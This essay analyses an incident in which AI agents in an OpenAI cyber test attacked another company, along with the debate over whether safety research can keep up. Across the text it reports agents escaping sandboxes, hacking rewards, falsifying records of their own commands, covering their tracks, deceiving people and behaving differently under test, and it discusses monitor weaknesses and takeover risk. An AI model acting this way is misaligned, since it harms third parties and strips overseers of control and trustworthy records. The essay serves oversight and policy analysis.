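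Cutting off the internet removes the most dangerous connection, but OpenAI then has to supply everything a task needs in advance. If it forgets a file, the task becomes impossible, like the ones in May, so the new rule is safer only if agents also learn to stop when they can't finish.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It's much better to find such flaws this way than during a training run, but the search can't prove that none are left, and a stronger model may find flaws that today's models missed.

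If an agent does get out, OpenAI can now stop it faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Output also stops if the system fails. In July, by contrast, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every job using the research model's family by the 23rd, then found another version still running and shut it down on the 29th.

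The halt system wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI now sets a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, which deals with that mistake more directly.

### Lost control, poor security or "rogue" agents?

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and considers it evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Its technical report also calls the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Both descriptions can be true, but people who emphasise the unusual conditions will expect fewer repeats once OpenAI has fixed them.

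There is a good case that this was largely an ordinary security failure. OpenAI left its monitors off, one team didn't pass on what it had seen, and staff misjudged an alert. When OpenAI later ran a version of the test with the scaffold and instructions it uses for customers, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

Even that reduction may not be enough when many agents are running. If 700 of 20,000 agents joined the attack, the rate was 3.5%. A hundredfold reduction would bring it to 0.035%, or 350 agents in a million runs of a similar test. Customers rarely set tasks like ExploitGym, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but customers also run far more agents.

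Poor security is a better explanation for how far the agents got than for why they tried. The agents on the German wiki had harmless tasks, and AISI saw similar misconduct from another developer's model. Both incidents suggest that such misconduct comes at least partly from how developers train their models.

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July in a limited sense. For nine days, it didn't know that they had attacked another company, so it couldn't decide whether to stop them. Once staff understood what was happening, they were able to shut the tests down, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. The loss of control would be much more serious if an agent resisted being shut down.

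Many headlines instead describe the agents as "going rogue". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) uses the phrase for the models in AISI's test, while Techdirt rejects it in the title of its article. The word suggests that an agent has turned against its makers for its own reasons. In July the agents were mostly trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had given them, under conditions OpenAI had chosen. Calling them rogue can draw attention away from those choices. The agents can't be defendants in a lawsuit, and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the breach.

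It would also be misleading to call the attack a simple malfunction, because METR found agents that recognised it was outside their task and joined anyway. Some stopped working on their own task to help the group. AISI's word, "unsanctioned", is more precise because it means that nobody authorised what the agents did, without implying that they had rebelled or that the people who set up the test weren't responsible.

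## Can safety research keep up?

By late 2026, AI safety researchers had found many dangerous behaviors in agents. But they often found them late, seldom proved what caused them, and had little evidence that a fix for one model would work in the next. Developers were also speeding up. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

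### Four conditions

A testable definition of "keeping up" is that researchers do four things for each dangerous behaviour: find it before the developer releases the model, understand its cause, have a remedy, and show that the remedy still works on the next model. If researchers managed each step for 80% of dangerous behaviours, and success at one step didn't affect the others, they would manage all four for only 41%.

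Developers do find some problems in time. OpenAI's tests exposed deception in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch, and the company held the model back. But a test before release couldn't have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is generally too late, because a misaligned model could already have started running unauthorised copies inside the company or interfered with the training of its successor.

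Researchers had also seen warning signs before the attack in July, but finding them didn't prevent a much worse case of the same behavior. In May, METR published a review of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped their sandboxes, and some had tried to cover their tracks.

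The causes of an incident are harder to establish. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The strongest evidence would come from an ablation, in which the developer retrains a model without the suspect material and checks whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI attributes the July attack to reward hacking, persistence and habits of collaboration. That explanation is plausible, but retraining without the suspect tasks would test it much more directly.

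Remedies exist for many of these problems. Limits on what an agent can reach, such as a sandbox with no internet connection, are the easiest to check. Confirming that training has changed what a model will try to do is harder. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to follow written rules against deception, and its rate of covert misconduct in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that recognising a test reduced misconduct. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

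The last condition, that a remedy still works on the next model, has the least evidence. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 told suppliers no lies that testers could find, but the following month Fable 5 lied to suppliers again. Continued training can also make a model's behaviour worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models, as reinforcement learning progressed, increasingly favoured what a grader seemed to prefer over what the user had asked for. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July test, but they were also more aware of being tested, so this is only partial evidence of a lasting repair.

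### A simple model of the lag

Suppose the length of task agents can complete doubles every *d* months, and a thorough study of one model takes *s* months. When the study ends, the newest agents can handle tasks longer than those of the model studied by a factor of

2^(*s*/*d*)

If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, during a six-month study. Researchers who finished studying an agent with a 12-hour time horizon would then face new agents with a horizon of about 34 hours. The table includes METR's original doubling time of roughly seven months, the recent one of about four, and two months in case progress speeds up again.

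| Length of study | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

The doubling time could be shorter than four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts it at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the factor for a six-month study to 3.3.

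The model makes the situation look worse than it is in some ways. Much of what researchers learn about one agent applies to the next. For example, a scoring rule that rewards cheating can lead an agent to cheat whether its horizon is two hours or two days. Developers can start studying an agent months before customers get it, and different teams can study several agents at once. A longer horizon also doesn't make an agent proportionally more dangerous, because the harm it can do depends on its permissions.

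But the model includes only the time needed to study a behaviour. If building and checking a remedy takes another six months, the factor is 8. New behaviour can also appear suddenly. Researchers who spent 2025 studying single agents would have learned little about how a thousand of them would organise themselves on a message board.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's estimate comes from the most detailed outside study of AI research at any developer so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, staffing, computing and AI use.

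The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress has been "around twice" as fast, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The result also concerns well-specified tasks, the kind on which agents have improved fastest, so it can't show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at running a shop.

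METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, AI contributes 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI help Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old pace. People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

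Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress probably requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

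1. Better models come from more computing and from better methods. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
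3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra settles on about ten times as much work, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which fits, though people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Kwa (2026) derives a lower bound from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which under standard economic assumptions means coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

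### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy requires the pace of progress to have doubled, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The company must also think that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

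Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said it didn't think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and relying on expectations makes sense because benchmarks can show that research has sped up only after it has happened. But Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the public report, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision came early, late or on time.

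Earlier reports give some reason to suspect that it came late. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

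In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic also warned in its October prospectus that it might identify a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. A developer that doesn't know how fast it is moving can't plan how much time its safety work needs.

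Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring. It plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans systematic alignment assessments and outside review of its risk reports. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

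### What outside evaluators can see

METR and Redwood Research had six days to investigate how OpenAI's agents behaved in the July attack. Reading all 70,000 of the agents' messages and files at one minute each would have taken 24 people working eight hours a day for all six days, so a small team has to let AI models do much of the reading. The investigators discovered only on the second-to-last day that agents had been falsifying records of their own commands. They also examined only activity from 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't rule out successful tampering after that.

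Under the lag model, the newest agents advance by only about 3% during a six-day study, so its findings are almost completely up to date. But such a short study lacks depth. Researchers who discover something on day five have one day left to find out what it means, and no time to run an ablation. Longer studies go deeper but describe older agents. Evaluators can avoid this trade-off only by starting earlier, which means working inside the company while it trains the model.

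Using AI to read the records can make checks less reliable. METR (2026) tested whether one model could detect that another was secretly pursuing a second task, and found that accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two. The newest agents most need checking, but an evaluator may have no stronger model to read their records. Using AI also makes the checks less independent. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the autumn study, mostly to analyse data. Kwa notes that Claude, but no second person, checked the mathematics in his estimate of how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's researchers.

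Evaluators with full access to a developer's evidence may still be unable to publish all of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the problem worse. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

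Companies also decide what evaluators may examine. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion on this, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result. But that division is one of the most important things to know when judging whether safety research can keep up.

Evaluators of every kind can learn less from a test when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 often did in Anthropic's audits. More time and fewer redactions wouldn't solve this. Evaluators would have to watch agents doing real work inside the company, which they can do only with the company's permission.

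### Embedded assessors

The industry's answer is to let outsiders work inside the companies. In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to hold the company to account over information it can't publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff now have workspace and equipment at the company. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

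In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI names the four organisations it chose: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether training encourages models to subvert the systems that control them, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect it in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

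These projects address the right gaps. Apollo Research can look at training and internal use, where the July attack began, and Transluce is checking the tests OpenAI uses to make release decisions. Apollo Research has also secured the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under, so if it finds no problems, readers will be able to judge whether it searched widely enough. But if recent trends continue, the agents' time horizon will double by the end of a four-month study, so a single pilot can't replace permanent access.

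NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he approves of the four organisations and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, a power banks don't have over their supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that one member of the team studying Anthropic declined a job offer from the company.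 A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The criticism that METR lacks authority is hard to answer. METR can inform the public about a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it, and it has noted that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. The criticism that METR isn't useful is weaker. Its staff publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own acceleration, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although nobody has shown that the dispute led to the announcement. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

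### People and money

Nobody has published a reliable comparison of what AI companies spend on safety and on capabilities. The cancelled check at Anthropic would have been a first step toward one. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but it dissolved the team responsible for this work less than a year later.

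The available counts of people and papers are older and approximate. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and related work. If each cost $500,000 a year, all 1,100 would cost $550 million a year. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent about $5 billion, roughly nine times as much, on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022.

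These figures can overstate or understate the amount of safety work. Much of the research doesn't fit neatly into either category. Training models on human feedback, for example, began largely as safety research but also made chatbots far more useful. Company researchers don't publish everything they do, and one engineer who fixes a sandbox may prevent more harm than many papers. Even so, a field this small in 2025 would have had to grow extremely fast to keep up with the growth in what it studies.

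### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI makes capability researchers several times as productive, it could do the same for safety researchers. In Cotra's simple model, ten times as much work with the same computing power produces about 3.2 times (√10) as many discoveries. Safety and capability teams with the same AI help would both speed up by that factor, so safety would fall no further behind. If a company also doubled the computing power for capability experiments but not for safety, capability research would go 4.5 times as fast. How a company divides its computing power may therefore matter more than how many safety researchers it employs.

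So far, AI has done best at safety work with a clear right answer. OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of the company's hardened virtual machines, and engineers could confirm each one by testing whether it worked. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested agents on a model in which researchers had planted a hidden flaw. A single agent found the root of the problem in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Today's models would presumably do better. The researchers could score the answers because they already knew what the flaw was, but they couldn't do this for a flaw that nobody knows about.

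AI has done worse when the work requires judgement. Designing new tests for AI systems is a large part of safety research, and METR found none of the models' attempts at it useful.

Checking AI's output could become the main bottleneck. If AI proposes 1,000 remedies, of which 50 would work, a check that passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad lets through 45 good remedies and 95 bad ones. Only 32% of the remedies that pass would work. A second, independent check with the same pass rates raises this to 81%. But if another copy of the same model does the second check, it will probably share many of the first one's blind spots, as happened with the AI chief executive and AI shopkeeper of Anthropic's vending business. A misaligned model might also approve a bad remedy on purpose. At least one of the checks therefore has to be done by people or by a different kind of test, and making AI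 ten times faster would not by itself speed up either of these tenfold.

### What the experts expect

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The July agents' efforts to fool a scoring program are good evidence that this is happening, but much weaker evidence for the three-year timeline, which also depends on how quickly capabilities grow and whether companies can still shut their agents down.

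According to the Center for AI Safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. The two views are consistent if the hardest problems haven't appeared yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger argued that people can still check most of what today's models do but will lose that ability as models surpass them, and that training on very long tasks may favour agents that seek power. If he is right, success with current models is weak evidence that the same remedies will work later.

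Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that developers should be building powerful agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are. Such a system could also guard an ordinary agent. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if that chance was too high.

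This would avoid relying on one goal-seeking model to police another. The main difficulty is that anyone could turn a good enough predictor back into an agent. AutoGPT was a loop around a model that only produced text, and a similar loop could query a Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carry it out. Bengio's proposal therefore needs rules for how people use the system as well as a new way to build it. In October 2026, he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies, whereas Hubinger chose to work on the problem from inside one.

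The companies themselves propose controlling the pace of development. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and Brinsa reports that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Slowing down would help with all four conditions. In the lag model, lengthening the doubling time from four months back to seven cuts the factor for a six-month study from 2.8 to 1.8, without any improvement in the research itself. But Anthropic has made any slowdown depend on its competitors.

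Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect safety research to have more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after a capability is invented, organisations need years or decades to build products around it, change how they work and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that making models safe can be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A convincing email, for example, may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They put more trust in safeguards around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and audits, and in making institutions more resilient.

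The accidents with deployed agents largely support the argument for safeguards. A narrower access token would have saved PocketOS's database whatever the model intended, and that remedy will work just as well on the next model. Many ordinary businesses do adopt AI slowly, but AI companies use new models for their own research before anyone else can. The July attack started inside one such company, and the acceleration that METR measured happened inside another.
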